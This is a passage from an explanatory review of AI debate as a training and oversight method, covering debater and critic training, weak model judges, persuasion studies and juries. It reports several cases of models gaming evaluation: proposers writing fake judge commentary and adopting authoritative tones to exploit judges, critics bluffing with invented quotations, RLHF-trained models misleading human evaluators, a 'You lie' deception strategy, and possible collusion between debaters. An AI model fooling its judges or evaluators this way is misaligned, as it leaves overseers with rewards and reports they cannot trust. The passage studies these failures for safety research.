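People found both models more persuasive after DPO, and the gains were larger when the instructions also named a strategy to use. GPT-4.1 rated both models clearly less persuasive after imitation, and it rated the DPO models about as persuasive as the original ones. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more persuasive to people without making it more persuasive to a model judge. GPT-4.1 may prefer the polished prose of the original models over the style of forum comments, though the study did not test this. Most of the topics are matters of opinion, and Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the more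 persuasive arguments had truer conclusions.

### Rewarding a debater for winning

A debater can also learn by arguing, receiving a verdict and adjusting. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with debaters based on Claude 2, using 1,586 QuALITY questions. Earlier models had struggled to engage with an opponent, so each debate consisted of one argument for each answer, written without seeing the other. The judge read both arguments, and the reward for each was the judge's preference for the answer it defended. In a second version, the team also used the answer key to train the judge.

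The debaters became more persuasive with training, and best-of-N sampling improved them further. Training the judge raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%, averaged over debaters of varying strength. When the team compared weaker debaters with stronger ones, judge accuracy showed no strong trend, so training the debaters had no clear effect on it. This is consistent with Arnesen and colleagues' statement that earlier debate training failed to produce a significant increase in judge accuracy.

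The judge seemed to learn to read arguments better. A second judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67% accuracy on new questions. The trained judge also made fewer mistakes when a strong debater defended the wrong answer against a weaker opponent. Khan and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5-Turbo became a better judge when fine-tuned on correct answers, but not when fine-tuned on human judges' written reasoning. However, training a judge on correct answers has to start with questions that somebody can already answer.

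### Training against a copy of itself

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. For the debaters, they used a version of Llama 3 8B modified to read texts as long as the QuALITY stories. They trained the judge first, because an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants had any training. They fine-tuned it on 1,611 transcripts from earlier studies, labelled with the human judges' verdicts and confidence. Roughly 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong, but the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated. They did not train it further once they began training the debaters.

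The debater started with imitation. It learned from 2,574 speeches, about a fifth of them from human debates and the rest from Khan and colleagues' strongest debater. Then it debated copies of itself:

1. Two copies defend opposite answers, and one of them is the target of training. The target writes two versions of its opening speech, and the opponent writes one.
2. The debate splits in two, one for each version of the opening. In each, the target writes two versions of its reply, which makes four complete debates.
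3. The judge reads all four and states how likely the target's answer is to be right.
4. The reward for a reply is the judge's confidence at the end of the debate that contains it. The reward for an opening is the average over the two debates that grew out of it.

Suppose the debates that follow opening A end with 80% and 60% confidence in the target's answer, while those that follow opening B end with 50% and 30%. A's reward is 0.7 and B's is 0.4. Standard DPO would record only that A was better, so it would treat this the same as a win by 0.55 to 0.50. Arnesen and colleagues instead convert the two rewards, *r*_A and *r*_B, into a target probability that A is the better speech:

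*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

They set γ to 7, so rewards of 0.7 and 0.4 give a probability of 89%, and rewards of 0.55 and 0.50 give 59%.

The model's own preference between the speeches depends on how much training has changed their probabilities. If A is now *a* times as likely as it was before this stage of training, and B is *b* times as likely, the model's preference for A is

1 / (1 + (*b*/*a*)^*β*)

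With *β* (beta) set to 0.5, training adjusts the weights to bring this number close to *P*. The number reaches 59% when A has become about twice as likely relative to B, and 89% when A has become about 67 times as likely. Large wins therefore change the model much more than narrow ones. A factor of 67 is modest for a whole speech, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of tokens. A small extra term in the loss also directly raises the probability of the better speech. After one round of training, models trained this way clearly beat a model trained with standard DPO.

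Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions, trained the model on them, and collected the same number of pairs from the improved model. They then took the model that had only imitated debates and trained it on both sets combined. They saved copies during this training and had them debate each other on 433 new questions. The win rate against the average copy rose from 31% for the imitation-only model to 67% for the final model. The final model beat the imitation-only model 82.5% of the time.

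Judge accuracy in self-play rose by four percentage points over the same period, although the debaters' training did not use the answer key. Accuracy also rose on the harder questions, where the imitation-only model would have chosen to defend the wrong answer. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive. By the end, the judge accepted about half of their answers, up from 36%, but was no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

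### What the opponent contributes

To find out why debate worked better, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments. The accuracies below are averages over the stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, read separately, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
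| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, read together, with replies to the opponent | 77% |

Averaging two separate judgments helps because it cancels out a judge's general readiness to agree. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in the correct answer after reading the case for it, and 60% confident in the wrong answer after reading the case for that one. The second judgment is mistaken, but it still leaves the correct answer a 40% probability. The average of 80% and 40% is 60%, so the judge chooses correctly. The average favors the correct answer whenever the judge finds the case for it more convincing than the case for the wrong one.

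Reading the cases side by side makes that comparison easier. Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy therefore appear even when neither side answers the other. The remaining two points seem to come from rebuttal, but they could also reflect differences between the models that wrote the speeches, since the consultants had been trained to persuade a judge who heard nobody else.

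Arnesen and colleagues separated the two explanations by training new debaters for debates with only one speech each. Judges were just as accurate with these as with the longer debates, so the replies seem to have added nothing. One-speech debate and one-speech double consultancy both give the judge two cases that do not respond to each other, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the models trained. There was no difference at the start of training. In the second half, judges were more accurate with the debaters' speeches than with those of any consultant, although the gap to the fully trained consultant was not statistically significant.

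An opponent can thus improve a model during training even if its rebuttals never change the judge's mind. A bare assertion may persuade a judge who reads it alone, but it tends to lose to a case with evidence, so a debater that relies on assertions earns less reward. Consistent with this, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story by the end of training as they had after imitation. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though their results varied so much that the decline was barely significant. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first.

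An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters in almost the same order as the trained judge did (the correlation between the win rates was 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Some of what the consultants learned seems to have worked only on the judge they trained with.

These results count more against the usual explanation of why debate works than against debate itself. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because the debaters would expose each other's errors, but in these debates the judge did about as well without the replies. The debaters may have written poor rebuttals, or the judge may have ignored good ones, and Arnesen and colleagues could not tell which. As in Khan and colleagues' debates, finding the right passage may matter more than refutation. Debate was 3.7 points ahead of double consultancy on the harder questions and 0.3 points ahead on the easier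 ones. An opponent may therefore matter more as questions get harder, although the difference may again come from training.

### Selecting strategies instead of changing weights

Researchers can study the effects of pressure to win without a training run by selecting among the instructions debaters receive. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They wrote 35 short strategies in seven families, including logic, emotional appeal, authority and deception (one strategy was simply "You lie"). The strategies competed in debates about QuALITY stories, with Qwen 2.5 models as debaters and judge. After each tournament, they discarded the lower-rated half of each family and had a model write new variants of the survivors. They repeated this for 20 generations. In a comparison run, they used the answer key to reward pairs of strategies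 that together led the judge to the correct answer.

Their main claim is that strategies selected for persuasion carry over better to new questions. They measured this by the gap between judge accuracy on the questions used for selection and on new ones. With the smallest model and only three questions for selection, accuracy was 11.67 points lower on new questions for strategies selected for truth and 2.27 points higher for those selected for persuasion. With 100 questions, the gaps for the two kinds of strategy differed by at most 3.2 points, and for one of the three models, the strategies selected for truth carried over better.

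Accuracy can be low even when the gap is small. Strategies selected using the answers to three questions can easily overfit to those questions, while those selected without answers have less opportunity to do so. The results are therefore stronger evidence that using very few questions is risky than that persuasion has any special benefit.

Reedi and colleagues also report that strategies with higher Elo ratings led to higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.892 in a run with ten questions. Some of that correlation may reflect only that incompetent debaters don't help a judge, because the calculation included a family of deliberately inept strategies, produced by keeping the losers in each round of selection. In another run, logic led the competent families for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. By then, the typical deception strategy was to pose as a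 leading authority and stress how widely experts agreed. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone.

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, used selection instead of training to test whether a critic has to improve along with the proposer, the model it criticises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles (from ARC-AGI-1) and formal mathematical proofs. It then wrote 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model acted as judge and estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. Choosing the solutions with the highest estimates stood in for training the proposer, and choosing the critiques that lowered the estimate most stood in for training the critic. The group measured whether the chosen solutions were correct, which matters more for training than whether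 each of the judge's verdicts was correct.

With no critic, stronger selection on the programming problems produced solutions that the judge rated higher but were correct less often, a small-scale case of judge hacking. On the visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points, so even a weak judge can be useful on some tasks. Adding a critic that had only been told to attack the solution improved accuracy on the programming problems and the proofs. Adding rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

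Optimising the critic or the rebuttals as well made no measurable difference on average. In this experiment, debate's benefit came almost entirely from having a critic, rather than from both sides improving against each other. When Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer extra thinking time equal in length to the critique and rebuttal, debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but not on proofs.

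The averages hide differences between problems. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually because they worked out a specific input on which the program failed. One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows how little a judge may check. The program used a wrong formula to calculate how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a centre with two points attached, the formula gives 6. One critique rightly rejected the formula but put the true figure at 4, and it lowered the judge's estimate of the probability that the program was correct to zero. A weaker critique of the same program had left that estimate at 59%. The true figure is 5: one step to the first point, one step back, and on average three more to reach the other.

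The finding that critics need no optimisation is provisional. Small effects would be hard to detect with so few problems. Arcadia Alignment also scored each solution by averaging over many critiques, and a follow-up analysis found that this averaging accounted for most of the benefit of extra critiques. A training run that generates only one or two critiques per solution would get a noisier signal. Reinforcement learning might also discover a trick that fools the judge on every problem, which selection cannot do because it treats each problem separately. A fixed critic could be easier to exploit with such a trick than one that keeps learning.

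### Training for approval with no opponent

Arnesen and colleagues' consultants did not make the judge less accurate, but they faced a judge trained to resist them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when ordinary people evaluate a model trained for approval. One model answered QuALITY questions and argued for its answers. Its reward came either from a model that predicted people's verdicts on such arguments or from one that predicted their general preferences between chatbot replies. Another model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

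The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
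|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Story questions, reward based on verdicts about arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward based on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14.3 points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. On the story questions, the models already invented or misused evidence before training, but afterwards they did so more plausibly and no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs became more tangled and harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet evaluators easily found its error. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct,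 the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

There are serious doubts about how far these figures apply to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' results still show that these models deceived careful people who were trying to catch errors, but the results are weak evidence that a standard training run would produce such models.

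*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides much larger-scale evidence, though about opinions rather than questions with known answers. Its experiments included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Those assigned to a persuasive conversation discussed one of 707 political issues with a model that argued for a fixed position. Persuasiveness here means how many percentage points further people's agreement moved than a control group's. Over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

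Hackenburg and colleagues compared imitation with selection on two Llama models. For imitation, they fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. For selection, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and they sent the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-N sampling with a scoring model trained on people's changes of opinion instead of a judge's verdicts.

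| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Selection by predicted persuasion | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Selection raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across all the models, the largest gain from further training or selection was 51%. Commercial models gained less from selection, perhaps because the replies to choose from varied less. Their developers' own training affected their persuasiveness more than selection did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

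Much of the persuasion seems to come from the number of factual claims, with each additional claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Models pressed for more facts may run out of well-supported ones. The false claims do not appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the larger Llama model was told to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

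Arnesen and colleagues' debaters also became more persuasive by giving more evidence, and their judge became more accurate. The debaters argued from a story, using verified quotations. In the political conversations, the model could assert anything, and nobody argued the other side or checked its claims before the person responded. These differences could explain why accuracy rose with more evidence in one study and fell in the other, but the models, tasks and audiences also differed. Checking quotations is unlikely to be enough, since Arnesen and colleagues' consultants could quote from the same stories and learned to quote less.

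## Training debaters against a weak model judge

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge to resist persuasion before they trained the debaters. A developer who instead uses an ordinary language model as the judge has to accept its errors. Random errors mostly slow training, but if the judge makes the same error on many questions, debaters can learn to cause it.

### Errors that model judges repeat

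Khan and colleagues capped the length of speeches because GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer ones. Newer judges vary in their preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave several models pairs of answers in which the longer answer added only filler. Three of the models favoured the longer answer, a Claude model slightly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them usually preferred the longer one, as they should.

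Judges also respond to the order in which the sides speak or are listed. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) used debates from debate.org, where audiences had voted on the winner, and balanced the sample so that the last speaker had won exactly half. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 816 of 1,284 debates, or 64%. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also favoured whichever side the instructions listed second. Both were still reasonable judges overall, agreeing with the audience 82% and 86% of the time on an unbalanced sample. Two of the researchers, who judged 75 debates by hand, agreed with the audience 77% and 79% of the time.

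Stronger judges also have this problem, but less severely. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the model MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring one side on average, but it cannot help when the critic always speaks after the proposer.

Confidence can sway a judge too. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used questions from TruthfulQA about common misconceptions, such as whether sharks get cancer. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in neutral terms, another defended a false answer forcefully, and a third judged between them. Neither side could reply to the other. Agarwal and Khanna weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence *c*, which combines the confidence the judge states with the probability it assigns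 to its choice:

weighted error rate = (sum of *c* over the wrong verdicts) / (sum of *c* over all verdicts)

Suppose a judge gives four verdicts with confidence 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and only the first is wrong. The ordinary error rate is 25%, but the confidence-weighted rate is 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%, because the judge was most confident in the verdict it got wrong.

All five models tested (3 to 14 billion parameters) sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. For most of them, the weighted error rate was lowest when answers were limited to between 90 and 120 words. With longer answers, it rose again for some models and stayed low for others. Most models made more confident errors on ordinary questions than on those written to trick them.

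The experiment gave the false answer an advantage because only the debater defending it was allowed to be forceful. It therefore shows that a confident manner can make a false answer more persuasive than a true one, but not that false answers are more persuasive when both sides argue equally forcefully. In debate training, both sides can learn to argue confidently.

### Why training finds these errors

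If a judge approves 80% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, a model that solves 60% of its problems earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Learning to solve every problem would raise its reward to 0.8. But if a certain writing style raised approval to 95% whether or not the solution was correct, adopting that style would raise the reward to 0.95. Correct and incorrect solutions would then earn the same reward, so nothing in the reward would keep the model's mathematics from deteriorating.

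Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. A debater can learn to do this without anyone intending it, because the reward is the same whatever the judge's reason for approving.

A trick for fooling the judge is also easier to learn than the skill of solving problems, because the same trick may work on every problem. Kenton and colleagues found evidence of this when they cut their training set to a fifth of its size. A model rewarded for matching the answer key then did much worse on new problems than one trained on the full set, while a model rewarded by a judge lost less of its reward on new problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics does. If so, even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a trick that it uses on all problems.

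A more capable judge may only delay reward hacking. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, every model trained alone on a judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. They hypothesise that a model strongly optimised against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent that source is, will find its flaws unless something is added to prevent this.

### A critic in the training loop

Kenton and colleagues propose adding a critic that trains alongside the model it criticises. They used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The debaters came from a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The debater model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.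 This setup imitates a company using its previous model to supervise the next one.

Each debate had four steps:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic, running on the same weights, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight verdicts on whether the final answer is correct.
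4. The two players split the reward in proportion to the verdicts, and the critic loses points for exceeding the word limit.

About half of the training examples taught the model to propose, and the other half taught it to criticise. Kenton and colleagues compared this setup with training on the same judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training on the answer key. In the runs with a judge, they used the answer key only for measurement.

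Without a critic, the share of correct solutions rose at first, then fell as the proposer learned to exploit the judge. The proposer added commentary written as if by the judge or an opponent, which appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems faulty. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

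When trained with a critic, the proposer did not develop the same set of tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem faulty. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about ambiguous wording, which seldom won a majority of verdicts. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm solutions it found correct. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received no reward for conceding. A critic told only to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

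Reward also overrode instructions when Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training brought its accuracy back to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs, with or without a critic. They call this a mild test. A bad goal learned in training may be harder to remove than one given in a model's instructions.

The critic's dishonesty matters less because Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first response when they deploy the model. The critic's purpose is to make the training reward more accurate, and in their view it may even lie to do so. This argument holds only if correct solutions still earn more reward than incorrect ones after the critic responds.

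### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which shows how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. It combines the number of correct solutions the judge approves (*TP*) and rejects (*FN*) with the number of incorrect solutions it approves (*FP*) and rejects (*TN*).

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

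A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose that 80 of 100 solutions are correct. At first the judge approves 70 of the correct ones and 6 of the incorrect ones, so its accuracy is 84%. Its MCC is (70 × 14 − 6 × 10) / √(76 × 80 × 20 × 24), or about 0.54. After the proposer learns to exploit it, the judge approves 76 correct solutions and 19 incorrect ones. Its accuracy falls only to 77%, but its MCC falls to 0 because it now approves 95% of both correct and incorrect solutions, so its verdicts no longer help distinguish them.

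In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

They also compared the highest accuracy that each method reached on problems held back from training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
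| Answer key | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with the answer key raised the peak from 72.6 to 77.3, a gain of 4.7 points. Adding a critic raised it to 74.7, a gain of 2.1 points. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the answer key.

The percentage is sensitive to small errors because the gap is narrow. The share recovered would be about 24% if debate's true peak were one point lower and about 67% if it were one point higher. The figures come from three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is the higher of the two, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

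The levelling off is more useful to a developer than the two extra points. To stop a run at its peak, a developer must know when accuracy has begun to fall, which requires an answer key. If a method stays near its best for many steps, the developer doesn't need to know this. Kenton and colleagues have shown this only for mathematics, where a solution has one checkable answer. They expect judges to have more trouble detecting persuasive but unsound arguments on questions of value or taste.

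### When the critic learned to mislead

Wells and colleagues (2026), working at about the same time, also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, but their results were more worrying. Solutions became more accurate, and with the weak judge they improved more than in training without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly and emphatically, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes approved of the solution at first, then attacked it in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge was also swayed by the critic, but more slowly.

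Solutions can improve even as the judge becomes less accurate, as long as correct solutions still receive more reward on average than incorrect ones. For example, if 80 of the same 100 solutions are correct, and the critic's arguments lead the judge to approve only 16 correct solutions and 1 incorrect one, the judge is right 35 times out of 100, which is worse than guessing. But a correct solution still has a 20% chance of approval and an incorrect one has a 5% chance, so the proposer gains by being correct.

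A critic that fools the judge does less damage than a proposer that fools it, until the judge rejects nearly every proposal and no longer distinguishes correct ones from incorrect ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to the tasks. Wells and colleagues used an easier set of competition problems, most of which their starting model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve. To leave room for improvement, they restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that can already tell correct answers from incorrect ones has little to learn about mathematics, so rhetoric may be the easiest way for it to increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, on which the models still had to learn both to propose and to criticise answers.

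The studies also differed in their models and training methods. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and updated all the debater's weights. Wells and colleagues' weakest judge was Llama 3.1 8B, far smaller than the debater it supervised. Their main curves come from one run of each type, and they put more effort into the instructions for debate than for the comparison without a critic.

Limits on the critic are the best-supported explanation, because Kenton and colleagues report a similar failure in their own set-up without them. In preliminary runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy then collapsed. These runs used the same types of problems, debaters and judge as the successful runs, so harder tasks and stronger models were evidently not enough for training to succeed. However, neither study varied one factor at a time,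 so the relative importance of the other factors is unknown.

### Word limits and rebuttals

The critic already has an advantage because it reads the solution before attacking it, and the word limit keeps it from gaining another by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless a developer restrains the players. Their limit worked at up to 150 words, although at that length the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate.

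The drawback is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. A critic might find a subtle flaw in a proof, run out of space to explain it, and lose to a well-written but false solution. A developer without an answer key would also struggle to set the limit, because they could see that the critic was winning every debate but not whether its criticisms were correct.

Allowing the proposer to reply is another way to restrain the critic. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weakened judge that could not reason privately and had to respond in under 50 words. Against this judge, the critic bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and its MCC declined less. Its accuracy came close to that of the ordinary judge in debates without a reply.

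Letting the proposer reply brought no advantage with the ordinary judge. This fits the earlier finding that rebuttals rarely changed judges' verdicts in debates between untrained models, though Elasky and colleagues did not conclude from it that rebuttals have no value in training. Rebuttals may matter mainly when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge cannot detect the bluff unaided. Even then, the replies fell well short of reasoned argument, since the proposer also learned to use capital letters and make accusations.

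Two simpler measures failed to stop the hacking. In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the better one, which led to faster hacking than judging each solution alone. Both solutions came from the same proposer, which could use the same tricks in each. Arnesen and colleagues' judge, which had gained most of its accuracy from comparing two cases, saw cases that defended opposite answers. The second measure made the proposer write in short numbered steps, which also lowered peak accuracy.

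Kenton and colleagues also report that preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. They conclude that the critic has to train along with the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, however, a fixed critic was enough. Prolonged training may have produced tricks that selection could not, but neither study tested this.

Training both players is slower. For stability, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, to a quarter of the usual value. Debate took longer to reach its peak because only half of the examples were devoted to solutions. Using separate weights for the critic would stop the two roles from interfering, but would double the memory needed.

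A better critic would not remove every obstacle either. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic alone. It learned to label solutions correctly fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic. The rules of the game may also make the judge's task harder. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and the critic can expose a faulty step without showing whether it is, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

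### Juries

If one judge has a predictable weakness, a developer could use several judges that do not share it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue for this on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which Carro and colleagues summarise. In recursive formats such as prover-estimator debate, the judge decides only the smallest claims, and systematic errors there can let a dishonest debater win. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the same problem when the final judge is a person.

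A judge should therefore be hard to fool even on the worst claim a debater could steer towards. Voudouris and colleagues regard this worst case as crucial, and high accuracy on typical claims does not guarantee it. A judge that errs on one claim in a hundred scores well on an ordinary test, but a debater who can find that claim every time will always win.

Voting helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates the correlation *ρ* between judges' errors, which is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err together. For juries of MiniMax models, *ρ* was between 0.66 and 0.71 on one test set, and for Qwen3 juries it was at least 0.94. Under the paper's formula, which treats some questions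 as harder than others for every judge, three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach a majority accuracy of only 70.4% when *ρ* = 0.7.

Combining different models in a panel of judges helps less than the panel's size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models scored 89.61% at judging whether answers were correct, while the best single model scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. The best models shared most of their mistakes, and choosing a jury whose members err on different questions would require knowing their errors in advance. Carro and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain from enlarging panels of model judges in debates.

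These averages may underrate juries as protection against hacking. A trick that works on one model doesn't necessarily work on another, as the differing preferences for length in *Judging the Judges* suggest. Padding a speech would help with some members of a mixed jury and hurt with others. Taking eight verdicts from one judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, offers no such protection, because it reduces random variation but leaves the judge's bias in place. But a debater in training would have thousands of attempts to find errors that most of the jury shares. None of these jury tests involved training a debater, so they don't show how long a mixed jury would resist hacking.

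### Replacing the contest with cooperation

Another proposal, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), removes the reward for persuasion and borrows from human mediation, where the parties try to settle their dispute instead of winning it. Two models that have independently reached different answers identify the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then reconsiders and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

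Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where exactly one of the two models started with the correct answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate cases, no interaction | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
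| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, and debate did no better than a coin flip between the two models' answers. Jiang and colleagues' theory predicts this for very weak judges. In debate, neither side can concede, so the outcome depends on the judge, whose choice approaches a 50/50 guess as its ability approaches zero. In resolution, the models usually settle the question before the judge decides. With the first pair of models, resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger judges.

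The table also shows that an overseer who always trusted the better of the two models would have done slightly better than resolution, on average. But the overseer would need to know which model was better, which may not be possible on new kinds of questions. With the first pair, reading two separate cases also worked better than resolution.

The main risk is that the models agree on a wrong answer. They ended in agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it provided almost no check against shared errors. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason honestly, and warn that false consensus could make people rely too much on the result.

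They did not use the method in training, where this dependence on honesty would be a greater problem. If a judge approves nearly every shared answer, rewarding a pair of models for its approval trains them to agree, whether or not they are right. Debate rewards the critic when the proposer loses, which gives the critic an incentive to dispute a wrong answer. This works only while both models compete to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that debaters that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting debate training with models that do not yet collude, so that the reward can discourage collusion from the start.

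## How people judge model debates

Irving and colleagues designed debate for human judges, but people are too slow and expensive to judge the thousands of debates in a training run, so developers mostly use models as judges. In some studies of human judges, people decide which debater argued better, usually about matters of opinion. In others, they decide which of two statements is true, and researchers compare their answers with an answer key. Models score well when people rate their arguing, but researchers need an answer key to tell whether a debate helped its judge.

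### What raters reward

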